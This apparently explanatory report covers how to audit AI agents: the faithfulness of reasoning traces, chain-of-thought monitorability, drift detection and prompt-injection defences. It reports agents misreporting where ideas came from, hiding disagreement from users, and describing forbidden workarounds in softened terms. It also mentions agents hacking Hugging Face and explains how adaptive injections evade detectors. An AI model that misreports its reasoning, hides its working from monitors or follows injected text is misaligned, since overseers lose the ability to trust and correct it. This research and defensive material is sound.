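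OpenAI's version of the test has a second model read the reasoning and judge whether the cue influenced the answer. On a set of health questions called Patient Opinion, the cue shifted GPT-6 Astra's answers, but the model's reasoning seemed to justify them independently of the cue. This made the influence harder to detect than in the older GPT-5.6 Sol, even when the two models' reasoning was equally long. Yet Astra's final answers to the same questions acknowledged the cue more often than Sol's did. An auditor who read only the reasoning would have missed some of these acknowledgments.

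Davies and Bearman report that Anthropic's internal tests consistently find some unfaithful reasoning, though less of it in more powerful models. They also found that no leading developer publishes results for all three kinds of test, and that companies measure faithfulness differently, so their scores are not comparable.

The bank could run a cue test on its own agent. It could add a memory saying that Alice prefers her old account, 3310, keep the runs in which the agent pays that account, and count how often the reasoning mentions the memory. This would show how well the agent reports one planted influence, but the agent might report others better or worse.

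### Predicting behaviour from explanations

Another test asks whether an explanation helps someone predict what the model will do. Mayne and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, had other models predict a model's behaviour with and without its explanations. They measured the gain as a share of the possible improvement:

(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

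The explanations raised accuracy by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points, which was 11% to 36.5% of the possible improvement. For instance, a rise from 70% to 81% would correct just over a third of the wrong predictions. The researchers reached the same conclusion when they used chains of thought instead of explanations written for users. Increasing the models' reasoning effort made little difference.

This is more encouraging than *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?* (2024), which checked models' explanations against the same models' later answers. For example, if a model names the words that determined its answer, researchers can remove those words and ask again. The results varied so much by model and dataset that the paper concluded such explanations cannot generally be trusted. Those models are now very old, but even in the newer study, about two-thirds of the wrong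 predictions stayed wrong with the best explanations. An explanation can also describe a model's usual behaviour accurately and still be wrong about a particular decision.

### Resampling the reasoning sentence by sentence

*Thought Anchors* (2025) tests the reasoning by experiment. It applies the idea of redrawing a step to single sentences:

1. Cut the reasoning off just before a sentence.
2. Let the model continue many times, writing a new sentence and everything after it.
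3. Keep the continuations in which the new sentence means something different.
4. Compare their final answers with those of continuations that keep the original sentence.

Suppose the agent writes "I'll use the account from the lookup" before it pays Alice. If it pays account 5521 in 90% of continuations with that sentence but in only 50% with a different sentence, the original sentence affected which account it paid. If both figures are 90%, the sentence made little difference, even if it sounds like the reason.

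In two small open models derived from DeepSeek-R1, sentences that contained plans or expressed uncertainty affected the answer more than sentences that contained calculations or recalled facts. Someone checking an agent's reasoning might therefore start with sentences such as "wait, I should check whether this account is current".

The method shows which sentences of the reasoning affected the action, but not which inputs affected the reasoning. In the refund example, replacing the sentence "the policy allows refunds up to $100" might change nothing, because the model can still read the policy in its history. The method also requires restarting the model partway through its reasoning, which outsiders often can't do with closed models. It takes a lot of computation too, since testing 60 sentences with 100 continuations each requires 6,000 continuations.

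### Whose idea it was

In *XYEval*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) tested how agents respond to bad advice from users. For most tasks, a model that had seen the correct solution wrote a plausible but wrong suggestion, such as changing the wrong file. The researchers added this suggestion to the user's request and changed nothing else, so an agent could ignore it and still succeed. All five models did worse on most of the six benchmarks. On one set of command-line tasks, Gemini 3.1 Pro's success rate fell from 67.4% to 36.0%.

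Because the researchers knew where each suggestion came from, they could check whom the agents credited. A judge model went through runs on coding tasks and collected claims that presented an idea either as the agent's own or as the user's. It then picked out the claims about the misleading suggestion. Agents presented the idea as their own more than twice as often when the user had suggested it as in control runs without the suggestion. (The control rate was not zero, perhaps because the judge made mistakes or because agents sometimes had the same bad idea themselves.)

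In one run, a user wrongly blamed a login form for not cleaning its input. The agent later wrote, "Initially, I thought this was just a data cleaning problem". An auditor who believed this sentence would attribute the mistake to the agent and might never look at the user's message. Attribution methods that delete or change that message don't depend on the agent remembering where the idea came from.

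The reasoning also contained things the agents didn't tell users. On simulated customer-service tasks, Gemini agents recognised the flaw in the user's suggestion, or the policy against it, in 92.1% of runs on average. In 23% to 34% of those runs, depending on the model, they never expressed disagreement to the user. Someone who read only the conversation would have thought these agents had missed the problem.

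### The same mistake under different labels

In *The Self-Correction Illusion*, Chen, Su and colleagues (2026) ran the relabelling experiment that Pakhomov and Nijkamp cite. They inserted a wrong claim into a model's reasoning, such as 5 × 16 = 96, and kept only tasks where the model carried on without pointing out the error. They then added a copy of the claim as a user message, a tool result or a stored memory, and asked the model to check its reasoning. In the baseline, they asked for the same check without adding a copy. Each figure below is the share of 30 tasks in which the model explicitly said the claim was wrong.

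| Model and task | Own reasoning only | User message | Tool result | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B, logic | 0% | 93% | 27% | 77% |
| Llama-3.3-70B, maths | 0% | 60% | 3% | 87% |
| Qwen2.5-72B, maths | 17% | 43% | 43% | 70% |
| GPT-4o, maths | 40% | 90% | 87% | 83% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, maths | 53% | 93% | 90% | 93% |
| gpt-oss-20B, maths | 77% | 93% | 80% | 93% |

The researchers tested 12 combinations of model and task. In 10 of them, at least one new label produced a statistically significant gain, and the best label's gain ranged from 23 to 93 percentage points. Repetition alone doesn't explain the gains, because when Chen and colleagues repeated the claim inside Qwen's own reasoning, the rate rose by only 7 points, which was not significant.

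Relabelling did not significantly change the models' final answers. The models often worked out the right value without mentioning the wrong one. A log can therefore contain "5 × 16 = 96" above a correct answer that didn't depend on it, though a reader would naturally assume it did. In other cases, the error does affect the answer. On maths problems that Qwen had previously solved, it adopted a wrong claim 83% of the time when the claim appeared in its own reasoning, but at most 3.3% of the time when it had an external label.

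The models date from 2024 and 2025, and the effect may be smaller in newer ones. DeepSeek-R1 identified the error every time under every label, though in only 57 trials. Still, an auditor who suspects a particular claim may get a more useful answer by presenting it as someone else's statement than by asking the agent to check its own work. The auditor must first identify the claim, because a general warning that earlier thoughts might contain errors did not help.

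### What a monitor gains from the reasoning

METR's *Early work on monitorability evaluations* (2026) uses "monitorability" to mean the property that makes an AI system easier or harder to monitor. OpenAI defines it more narrowly, as whether a monitor can infer particular properties of a model's behaviour from its chain of thought. Reasoning can help a monitor without being completely faithful. For example, a monitor can raise an alarm when an agent writes "I'll skip the confirmation", even if the text leaves out most of what led to that choice.

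OpenAI measures monitorability with tests from Guan and colleagues' *Monitoring Monitorability* (2025). A monitor reads the model's reasoning, its actions and outputs, or both, and answers a question about the run:

- **Intervention:** did an added cue influence the answer?
- **Process:** did the model take a particular step, such as using a certain theorem?
- **Outcome:** does the result have a particular property, such as code that cheats its tests?

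The score, called g-mean², combines two rates:

g-mean² = true positive rate × true negative rate

A monitor that catches 80% of bad runs and clears 90% of good ones scores 0.72. One that flags every run scores zero, and one that decides by coin toss scores 0.25.

In OpenAI's tests of GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol, monitors that could read the reasoning did substantially better than monitors given only actions and final outputs. Longer reasoning was generally easier to monitor. Guan and colleagues also improved monitoring by asking the model follow-up questions and giving the monitor the model's reasoning about them, which suggests that explanations after the fact can add useful evidence to reasoning written beforehand.

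The scores depend on correct labels, which are hard to get for agents. *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability* points out that researchers often have to use rough rules to decide whether a run had the property in question. When OpenAI reviewed apparent failures in a test of whether agents wait for consent, most were disagreements between the monitor and the grader, such as over which file operation needed confirmation.

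### Less to read in newer models

Astra's reasoning was less informative than Sol's at most lengths, and a monitor that saw everything also generally did worse on Astra. OpenAI attributes most of the decline to shorter reasoning that omits or weakens the evidence, including more empty or nearly empty chains of thought. When Astra wrote as much as Sol, the gap largely closed on some tests but remained on others. Astra also used milder language in some coding tests, describing a forbidden workaround as ordinary code organisation, while Sol more openly described bypassing a constraint.

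One likely reason is that Astra needs to write less. The UK AI Security Institute, whose results OpenAI includes, tested models on competition maths without letting them write out their reasoning. It estimated that Astra succeeds half the time on problems with a difficulty rating of 30.9 minutes, compared with 3.6 minutes for Sol, although Astra may have seen some of the problems in training. Davies and Bearman cite media reports that Astra uses a "looped" design, which lets a model do more reasoning internally, but OpenAI has not categorically confirmed this.

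Training can also make reasoning less useful to a monitor. If developers penalise a model for writing about cheating, it may learn to keep cheating without mentioning it. However, Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026) notes that rewarding good reasoning steps might improve safety enough to justify some loss of monitorability.

### When to rely on reasoning text

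The best argument for relying on reasoning text is that a model must write down some of its working when a task is too hard to do internally. OpenAI tested this by telling Astra to solve difficult maths problems secretly while writing software. The problems required at least 1,000 tokens of output, and a monitor that could read everything noticed the extra work every time. Reasoning text also helped investigators after OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, who led the inquiry, said it would have been much harder without the agents' reasoning, according to Infobae's *OpenAI admite que GPT-6 Astra reduce la capacidad humana* (2026).

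This argument is much weaker for simple actions. Copying an account number into a transfer takes almost no reasoning, so the agent can pay the wrong person without writing anything that reveals why. A long plan to move money through several accounts would probably leave more evidence in the text. How much reasoning an action requires is therefore a better guide to the text's value than how convincing the text sounds. Fewer actions will require written reasoning as models learn to do more without it.

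Outside auditors often receive only summaries of an agent's reasoning. When the UK AI Security Institute ran Astra on long simulated cyberattacks, up to 80% of the summaries were missing. Auditors therefore can't treat a missing summary as a sign that the agent had nothing to report.

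## Detecting drift in a stream of text inputs

The methods described so far explain a single action or failed run, but drift appears only across many runs and can have several causes.

### Four kinds of change

| What changes | Example at the bank | What to monitor |
|---|---|---|
| What users write | Half of them start writing in Portuguese | Users' messages |
| What tools and documents return | The lookup tool adds a country code to every account number | Results from each tool |
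| The model or its instructions | The provider updates the model without notice | Outputs for a fixed set of prompts |
| The right answer | The confirmation limit falls from $1,000 to $300 | Decisions, checked against the current rules |

Older research on drift mostly concerns changes in the inputs or in the right answer. Xie (2026), in *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models*, also covers changes in the model, retrieval system, tools, user feedback and refusal policy.

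An agent's history mixes text from several sources, so it helps to monitor each source separately. For example, if a new version of the model adds longer notes to the history, a test on the whole history would show a change in the inputs even though users are writing the same kinds of messages as before.

Unannounced changes in models seem to be common. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) records the log-probabilities of the first token a model returns and tests whether recent values differ from earlier ones. This method could detect a single step of fine-tuning, and it found dozens of unexplained shifts across hundreds of API endpoints. It needs log-probabilities, which some reasoning models don't return.

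### Making columns out of text

Amazon's SageMaker Model Monitor is an early commercial system for detecting drift. *Amazon SageMaker Model Monitor* (Nigenda, Karnin and colleagues, 2022) describes its built-in tests for tables of data. For a column such as income, the software compares the average or the whole distribution with that in the training data.

Unlike tabular data, text has no columns to monitor for drift. *Beyond One Output* (2026) reports that interviewees who compare model outputs had no shared way to measure how texts vary. One participant wondered whether stories with different plots count as similar if they are all about a boy named Joe and a dog named Fido.

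To detect drift in text, a monitor first has to convert each text into values it can track. Embeddings are one option, but their individual numbers have no obvious meaning. Software can also group the embeddings into topic clusters and measure the share of texts in each, although texts on a new topic may be assigned to the nearest old cluster. Another option is to have a language model label each text with attributes such as "asks for a payment". These labels are readable, but they cover only the attributes that someone thought of.

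Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, get many readable columns without choosing them in advance. They pass each text through Llama 3.3 70B and use a sparse autoencoder to record which of about 61,500 labelled concepts appear in it. A language model wrote the labels, which can be wrong, so the researchers rewrote some before relying on them.

For text, Nigenda and colleagues used embeddings. Their example software averages the word vectors in each new text to get an embedding, then calculates that embedding's average cosine similarity to those of all the training texts. It raises an alarm if the average similarity for an hour's texts falls below a threshold.

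Tracking the average similarity between new requests and past ones can miss a large change. Suppose half of a bank's past requests concerned payments and half concerned cards, with a similarity of 1 within each topic and 0 between them. A new request on either topic then has an average similarity of 0.5 to the past requests, so the overall average stays at 0.5 even if the card requests disappear completely.

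*DetAIL*, an IBM tool (Madaan, Manjunatha and colleagues, 2022), uses a network trained to compress and reconstruct the embeddings of familiar sentences. It counts a sentence as drifted if the network reconstructs it badly. After training on insurance reviews, the tool separated new insurance reviews from other kinds of text with 82% to 99% accuracy. It also hides one word at a time to identify which words make a sentence look unfamiliar. In a news item about poor sleep, these included "parents" and "sleep".

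Telling insurance reviews from news is much easier than detecting most real drift. DetAIL also checks sentences one at a time. If card requests disappeared, it too would probably miss the change, because every remaining request would resemble earlier ones.

### Comparing two batches of text

A two-sample test compares whole batches. Gretton, Borgwardt and colleagues (2012), in *A Kernel Two-Sample Test*, introduced a widely used one based on the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). It works as follows:

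1. Take a batch of old texts x and a batch of new texts y, and turn them into embeddings.
2. Choose a function k that gives a high value to similar pairs.
3. Calculate MMD² = average k(x, x′) + average k(y, y′) − 2 × average k(x, y), without comparing any text to itself.
4. Mix the two batches, split them at random and recalculate. Repeat this many times.
5. Report a change if the original value is higher than, say, 95% of the shuffled values.

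In the payments and cards example, the average similarity is 0.5 among the old requests, 1 among the new ones and 0.5 between old and new. MMD² is therefore 0.5 + 1 − 2 × 0.5 = 0.5. Without drift it would be about zero. MMD uses the same similarities that did not reveal the change before, plus the similarity of the new requests to each other.

*Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests* (2016) studies another approach, which is to train a classifier to tell old texts from new ones and then test it on texts it hasn't seen, half old and half new. If nothing has changed, the classifier should be right about half the time. With 1,000 test texts, its accuracy would exceed 52.6% by chance only about 5% of the time.

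The texts that the classifier most confidently labels as new can help people see what changed. Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018), in *Failing Loudly*, found that classifiers of this kind helped characterise shifts and judge whether they were harmful. But a classifier may find a trivial difference. If every request contains the date, the classifier can reach 100% accuracy without any meaningful drift.

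Large batches cause a related problem, because a test can detect changes too small to matter. If the share of requests in Portuguese rises from 20% to 21.5% between two days with 10,000 requests each, the test reports a change, since a difference that large would occur by chance less than 1% of the time. Nigenda and colleagues therefore test whether the new data differ from the old by more than a chosen amount.

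### False alarms and delay

A daily test with a 5% false-alarm rate goes off about once every 20 days when nothing has changed. If the bank runs 50 such tests a day, for different tools, languages and topics, it can expect 50 × 0.05 = 2.5 false alarms daily. Staff would soon ignore them. Lowering each test's rate to 0.1% reduces the total to one false alarm every 20 days, but the tests then miss more real changes.

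Separate daily tests also discard evidence. Five slightly unusual days in a row are more suspicious than one, and the cumulative-sum rule, or CUSUM, takes this into account. Let Zₜ be a daily score, measured in standard deviations from its normal average. The rule is

Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + Zₜ − c), with an alarm when Sₜ > b

The allowance c keeps the sum near zero on normal days, and b determines how much evidence an alarm requires. The table shows approximate results for independent scores that follow a bell curve, with c = 0.5 and a drift that raises the average score by one standard deviation.

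| Rule | Days between false alarms | Days to detect the drift |
|---|---|---|
| Daily test at 5% | 20 | 4 |
| Stricter daily test | 340 | 25 |
| CUSUM, b = 4 | 340 | 8 |
| CUSUM, b = 5 | 940 | 10 |

With the same number of false alarms, CUSUM detects the drift about three times as fast as the daily test. Raising b from 4 to 5 delays detection by two days but makes false alarms much rarer. For a sudden, very large change, the daily test would do just as well.

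Figures like these may be too optimistic for agents, because successive interactions influence each other. Xie treats each interaction as a prompt, a response and any later feedback, all of which can depend on what came before. The operator uses this record to calculate a score, such as the rate at which users correct the agent, and applies an alarm rule to it. After an alarm, the operator may also have to recalibrate the agent's confidence estimates, since they were valid only under the old conditions. The paper is a discussion article without experiments, so it offers a way to organise monitoring but no evidence of how well it works.

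### Adjusting the monitor as data arrive

CUSUM needs a score chosen in advance, before anyone knows what will change. If the operator looks at the data and then picks the score that seems to have changed, the usual false-alarm calculations no longer hold.

Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting*, solve this by treating monitoring as a betting game:

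1. Using only past texts, the software guesses what has changed and chooses a scoring function f. For example, f could be 1 if a restaurant review mentions the atmosphere and 0 if it doesn't.
2. When the next text X arrives, the bet's return is r = f(X) minus the average of f over a set of texts from before any change.
3. The winnings become Mₜ = (1 + Mₜ₋₁)(1 + λr), where λ is the fraction staked. The added 1 is a new unit of money at every step, because a change could begin at any time.
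4. The software raises an alarm when the winnings reach a limit, such as 1,000.

If nothing has changed, the average return is zero however f is chosen. With a limit of 1,000, the monitor should process at least 1,000 texts on average before a false alarm. Zhou and colleagues prove this for independent texts as the comparison set grows very large. In their experiments, a comparison set of 30 texts was enough.

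They tested this on restaurant reviews, bird photographs and clinical notes. Monitors that adjusted their scoring function generally detected drift faster than those with a fixed one. In the restaurant test, the share of reviews mentioning the atmosphere rose from 52% to 88%. Even a fixed monitor designed to track this topic was slow to detect the change, because it is hard to write example texts that capture the right direction in an embedding.

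### Describing the change in words

An alarm is more useful if it comes with a description of the change, such as "more users are asking about closed accounts". In *Describing Differences between Text Distributions with Natural Language*, Zhong, Snell and colleagues (2022) showed GPT-3 samples from two sets of texts and asked how they differed. A second model then checked which suggestions held for more of the texts. On 54 tasks, their best system gave a description similar to a human's 76% of the time, and today's models are far more capable.

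Most later methods follow the same pattern. A model proposes differences between the old and new texts, software turns them into yes-or-no questions, and a judge answers these questions for texts that the first model didn't see. If "asks about a closed account" is true of 2% of the old texts and 9% of the new ones, the proposed difference also holds for texts that weren't used to find it.

A model can easily propose 50 differences, and at a 5% error rate two or three false ones would pass by chance. *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* (2026) compares two versions of a model. To limit these errors, it controls the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of accepted differences that are false.

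There is fairly good evidence that such descriptions can be accurate. Jiang and colleagues compared their top five concepts with known differences between datasets, giving 1 point for a match and 0.5 for a related concept. The average score was 0.75 for film genres and 0.8 for tones of voice. Their approach cost between an eighth and a half as much as having a language model read everything.

Zhou and colleagues used GPT-4.1 mini to propose the questions for one of their monitors. In the restaurant test, it proposed "Does the review mention ambiance or atmosphere of the restaurant?", and this monitor detected the change faster than all the others except one that was given the true difference in advance. They also studied an AI scribe, software that drafts clinical notes, at the University of California, San Francisco. After a known model update, the answers to the questions showed that clinicians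 were less often restructuring notes or removing redundant content. Rheumatologists independently reported that the notes had become better organised and less cluttered. Embedding-based monitors detected this broad change sooner, but the hospital's AI team found the questions more useful.

A correct description may still leave out the most important change. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (2026) points out that checking proposed differences can't show whether a method missed others. Zhou and colleagues warn that a model's description may include something that merely accompanies the real cause. For example, if a new branch opens in Lisbon and more payments fail, "more requests in Portuguese" would be true, but the failures may come from a different format for account numbers.

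### When staff can't read the text

Privacy rules often prevent a company's staff from reading what users write. *Privacy-Preserving Data Drift Detection and Recovery for Large-Scale LLM Applications* (Levit, Ledgard and colleagues, 2026) describes ProxyDrift, which Microsoft uses in a productivity suite with hundreds of millions of users. Inside the protected system, a language model labels each interaction on 17 attributes, such as intent, subject, tone and expected output. Software directly measures four more: the number of characters, the number of words, the language and the types of attached files. Only these labels leave the protected system.

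ProxyDrift checks whether the company's test questions still resemble real use. For each attribute, it calculates a distance d between the real distribution P and the test set's distribution O. It then shuffles O's percentages among the categories 50,000 times and finds the average distance. The alignment score is

a = max(0, 1 − d / average shuffled distance)

If d is 0.1 and the average shuffled distance is 0.5, the score is 0.8. Identical distributions score 1, and a test set no closer than a random reshuffle scores 0. The overall score is a weighted average of the attribute scores, and experts set the weights. Attributes that largely duplicate others get less weight, such as the number of words when the number of characters is already included.

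For one week of requests to create Excel files in April 2026, Microsoft's hand-made test set scored only 0.284. An artificial set of sampled label combinations, which a language model can turn into queries, scored 0.917. The product's accuracy, as rated by a model judge, fell from 4.29 to 3.71 out of 5 on the more realistic questions, so the old test set had probably made the product look better than it was.

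The artificial set was built to match the same statistics that the score measures, which makes the 0.917 less impressive. Choosing each attribute independently gave almost as high a score, 0.897. A better test is to have one model write a query from the labels and another label that query, then compare the two sets of labels. The average mismatch, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell from 0.282 to 0.158 after the researchers revised confusing categories.

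The labels were also somewhat related to users' satisfaction. Users gave a thumbs-down to 93% of interactions labelled as frustrated, compared with about 73% overall. But the labels describe users' requests, and the researchers leave retrieved documents and generated files to future work. ProxyDrift would therefore not detect when a lookup tool began returning account numbers in a new format. An update to the labelling model could also look like a change in users' behaviour.

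### Watching the error rate with few labels

A more direct approach is to monitor the agent's mistakes. This requires people to check its decisions, which is expensive, so the bank might have a second model judge most of them, although that model also makes mistakes.

Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, use a few human labels to correct the judge. In its simplest form, their estimate is

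error rate = judge's rate on unchecked cases + (human rate − judge's rate on checked cases)

Suppose the judge finds errors in 8% of 1,500 decisions that people haven't checked. In another 100 decisions, people find errors in 12% and the judge in 9%. The estimated error rate is then 8 + (12 − 9) = 11%. This estimate is correct on average however bad the judge is, but a worse judge makes it noisier. The full method gives the judge's ratings less weight when its past ratings have been less informative.

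The monitor raises an alarm when a cautious lower estimate of the average error rate since deployment exceeds the original rate by more than a set tolerance. The probability of ever raising a false alarm stays below a chosen limit, 25% by default in the experiments. This guarantee holds however the inputs change.

In a test with a small question-answering model, the researchers introduced harder questions at step 200. Each step provided one case with a human label and 15 without. The true average error rate passed the limit at step 280. The alarm came at about step 500 with the judge and at step 530 with human labels alone, so the judge shortened the delay by about 12%. Stronger judges helped more, and with GPT-4.1 the alarm came at step 450.

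Averaging over the whole period since deployment makes the monitor slow to detect a decline in a system that has long worked well. If an agent makes errors in 5% of cases for 900 days and then in 15%, the overall average takes another 900 days to reach 10%. Zhang and colleagues chose this average because they wanted to detect persistent decline. A bank would probably want to restart the average regularly.

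Unlike a test on inputs, this method can detect a change in the right answer. After the confirmation limit falls to $300, human reviewers would mark an unconfirmed payment of $400 as a mistake. Even if the judge still used the old limit, the correction would raise the estimate.

### The size of a change and the harm it does

In *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance*, Seegmiller and Preum (2026) tested whether larger changes in users' prompts harm performance more. Using real conversations with OpenAI's models, they fine-tuned small open models on prompts from one period, user group or place. They then gave each model prompts from a different period, group or place, and GPT-4o judged whether its answers were better than those of a model trained on data that matched the test prompts. They measured the similarity between sets of prompts with MAUVE,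 which is close to 1 when two sets are alike.

| Prompts come from | MAUVE | Model loses to rival | Model wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| A later period | 0.54 | 44% | 37% |
| A different user group | 0.61 | 87% | 2% |
| A different place | 0.05 | 88% | 1% |

Random samples from the whole collection had a similarity of 0.96. Prompts from different user groups were more alike than prompts from different periods, yet the models lost twice as often on the user-group prompts. Prompts from different places were far less alike, but the models lost on them at almost the same rate as on the user-group prompts.

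The comparison is not quite even, because in the tests over time the rival model's training data also covered the earlier months, so the two models had more in common. An answer can also lose to the rival's without being wrong. Within those tests, larger changes did go along with more losses. A rising measure of drift is therefore a reason to investigate, but its size is a poor guide to the damage.

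If half the bank's users switched to Portuguese, they would trigger every input monitor, though a capable model might handle their requests just as well. Lowering the confirmation limit changes only one number in the instructions but could make hundreds of payments wrong. Detecting deliberate manipulation through a single record requires other methods.

After an input alarm, the bank can have people check decisions from the part of the stream that changed. If they find 10 mistakes in 200 Portuguese requests and 9 in 200 English ones, there is little sign that the drift, though large, has caused harm. When the bank itself makes a change, such as setting a new limit, it can retest the agent before the change takes effect, without waiting for an alarm.

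## Detecting inputs written to manipulate the agent

A prompt injection may change only one record in one request, whereas drift appears across thousands of requests. To catch an injection, a monitor has to examine either that record's text or the record's effect on the agent's action.

### No syntax separates data from instructions

A language model reads the system message, the user's request and every tool result as one sequence of tokens, and any of these tokens can affect its next action. Many databases once had a similar weakness, which let attackers take them over by typing commands into forms meant for names and addresses. Programmers largely solved this by sending the command and the data separately, so that the database never runs the data as a command. A language model has no separate channel for data. The markers that show where a tool result begins are also tokens, and training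 only partly teaches models to take them into account, as the experiment by Liao and colleagues with trust labels showed.

A filter can't remove all instructions from outside text, because users often want the agent to follow the instructions in recipes, software manuals and to-do lists. An attack also doesn't have to look like a command. *AttriGuard* (He, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes one that reads like a company policy and got past a language model assigned to remove injected text. Similar wording in a genuine policy would be harmless. Whether the text is an attack depends on who wrote it and what the user asked for, and the wording doesn't reliably reveal either.

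### Judging the text

Many detectors are small classifiers, such as Meta's Prompt Guard, trained on examples of attacks and harmless text. A general language model can also act as a judge, reading the text and deciding whether it contains an injection. In one test from *Same Attack, Different Judge* (2026), six judges, including GPT-6 Astra, detected 95% to 98% of injections with no false alarms. The larger version of Prompt Guard 2 detected 64%, with false alarms on about 5% of clean cases, and the smaller version detected 11%. At the threshold used for the other systems, neither version would have flagged any of the attacks.

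Measured detection rates depend heavily on the test. *From Detection to Decision* (2026) pooled several public collections of attacks and harmless text, then set each detector's threshold so that it flagged 1% of the harmless texts. The detectors, which included a model judge, caught only 0.9% to 12.5% of the attacks. The judge was the best at ranking attacks above harmless texts, but a detector that ranks well overall can still miss most attacks at a strict threshold. *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (2026) therefore measures overall ranking separately from decisions at a strict threshold.

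Classifiers can also mistake ordinary instructions for attacks. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (2026) re-evaluated the most downloaded detectors and left out two because they flagged every harmless passage from README files, the instructions that accompany software. Only one of the detectors could take the user's request as input. Without the request, a detector can't tell whether the user wanted the instructions in a passage, such as the steps of a recipe.

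Even modest error rates add up over a run. If a classifier wrongly flags 5% of harmless tool results and a task needs ten of them, about 40% of harmless runs will have at least one false alarm, assuming the errors are independent.

Someone with access to the model's weights can look for signs of an injection in its hidden states. One method, TaskTracker, compares the hidden states before and after the model reads outside text. Other researchers have trained linear probes on agents' hidden states and reported near-perfect detection. However, *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* (2026) found that such probes respond partly to the surrounding conversation. For example, if most attacked runs in the training data concern payments, a probe can score well by detecting payments. The paper's remedy is to train on harmless conversations that closely match the attacked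 ones.

A model may also register an injection and ignore it. *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* (2026) therefore scores detectors separately on successful and failed injections and compares both with 1,000 harmless inputs built from the same templates.

### False alarms when attacks are rare

Suppose the bank's agent reads a million inputs, 100 of which contain attacks. A detector catches 90% of the attacks and raises a false alarm on 1% of the harmless inputs:

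- Real alarms: 100 × 0.90 = 90
- False alarms: 999,900 × 0.01 = 9,999
- Share of alarms that are real: 90 / (90 + 9,999) = 0.9%

At 10,000 inputs a day, staff would have to check about 100 alarms daily to find one attack. Even if the detector caught every attack, only 1.0% of alarms would be real. For half of the alarms to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.009%, or one in 11,000 harmless inputs.

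This problem doesn't show up in benchmarks because so many of their inputs are attacks. Attacks made up 88.2% of the mixture in *From Detection to Decision*, and at that share more than 99.8% of the same detector's alarms would be real. Most benchmarks are also too small to measure the low false-alarm rates that matter. A judge that makes no mistakes on 100 harmless texts could still have a false-alarm rate of 3%. To show with 95% confidence that its rate is below 0.01%, it would have to judge about 30,000 harmless texts without an error.

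A second check on the flagged inputs can help a lot. If its error rates match the first detector's and the two make mistakes independently, 81 manipulative inputs and 100 false alarms remain, so 45% of the remaining flags are correct. But two detectors that read the same text will often make the same mistakes, so a check that uses different evidence, such as the text's effect on the agent's action, is more likely to help.

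### Judging the effect on the action

Researchers usually test these defences on AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated banking, travel, office and workplace-chat tasks. They count how many tasks the agent completes when not under attack and how many attacks succeed. He et al. compared several defences on an agent using Gemini 2.5 Flash. The attack figures below are averages over four kinds of attack.

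| Defence | How it works | Tasks completed | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 57.6% | 16.9% |
| Prompt Guard | Trained classifier | 40.2% | 9.6% |
| PIGuard | Trained classifier | 34.8% | 0.9% |
| PromptArmor | Model that finds and removes injected text | 54.3% | 0.5% |
| CaMeL | Agent plans before reading outside text | 38.0% | 0% |
| AttriGuard | Tests the effect of outside text | 67.4% | 0% |

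These attacks were fixed in advance, which makes every defence look stronger than it is. He et al. also ran 61 cases in which an automated attacker knew how the defence worked and had up to 200 attempts. The attack success rate rose to 52.5% against PIGuard, 29.5% against PromptArmor and 6.6% against AttriGuard.

Four systems from 2026 judge effects, or the path by which outside text reached an action, in different ways.

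**CausalArmor.** Kim, Parmar and colleagues (2026), in *CausalArmor*, use leave-one-out whenever the agent proposes a sensitive action, such as a payment or an email. They remove the user's request and then each tool result, and calculate how much support each gave to the action:

support(X) = [log p(a | H) − log p(a | H without X)] / number of tokens in a

The system raises an alarm if any tool result's support exceeds the request's support minus a margin τ, which is zero by default. Here are some invented values for the payment to Alice:

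| Situation | Support from request | Support from tool result | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| User supplies the account number | 1.3 | 0.1 | +1.2 |
| Lookup tool supplies it | 0.7 | 0.5 | +0.2 |
| Planted text redirects the payment | 0.3 | 0.7 | −0.4 |

Only the last case raises an alarm. A second model then rewrites the tool result to remove instructions and keep the facts. The system also erases the agent's reasoning since that point and asks it to choose again, because the agent may already have believed the attacker's claims. When the system kept this reasoning, the average attack success rate rose from 0.3% to 1.75%. A 12-billion-parameter proxy calculates the support.

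In a harder test, the attacker followed the conversation and could alter a shop's product records. Attacks on Gemini 3 Pro succeeded 88.9% of the time without a defence and 3.7% with CausalArmor, while task completion fell from 73.6% to 71.0%.

**AttriGuard.** This system checks whether a tool call survives when outside text can still inform the agent but has lost most of its power to direct it:

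1. A model rewrites the tool results as neutral, third-person statements. For example, an instruction to send a report becomes a statement that the text mentions sending a report.
2. The agent chooses its next action again, with the same earlier actions but the rewritten results.
3. If the new run doesn't call the same tool, the system blocks the original call. If it makes an identical call, the original goes ahead.
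4. If the tool is the same but the details differ, a judge decides whether the original call fits the user's request.

The agent uses the rewritten text only for this check, since rewriting can lose details the agent needs. When He and colleagues made an agent work from the rewritten text alone, it completed 62% of tasks instead of 71%. The check roughly triples the time a task takes. He and colleagues excluded cases where the user lets outside text fully determine an action, such as "complete the to-do list in this file".

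*AgentWatcher* (Wang, Zou and colleagues, 2026) uses a proxy model's attention weights to find three short passages that seem to have influenced the agent's action. A small monitor model then applies written rules to those passages. One rule counts text as an injection if it is meant to divert the agent from the user's task, while others exempt instructions that the task requires or that come from a source the user named. Each check takes about eight seconds.

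The influence step may add little on AgentDojo. When the monitor read the whole context instead of selected passages, attacks succeeded just as rarely and task completion was only one point lower. Selecting passages helped more on some long documents.

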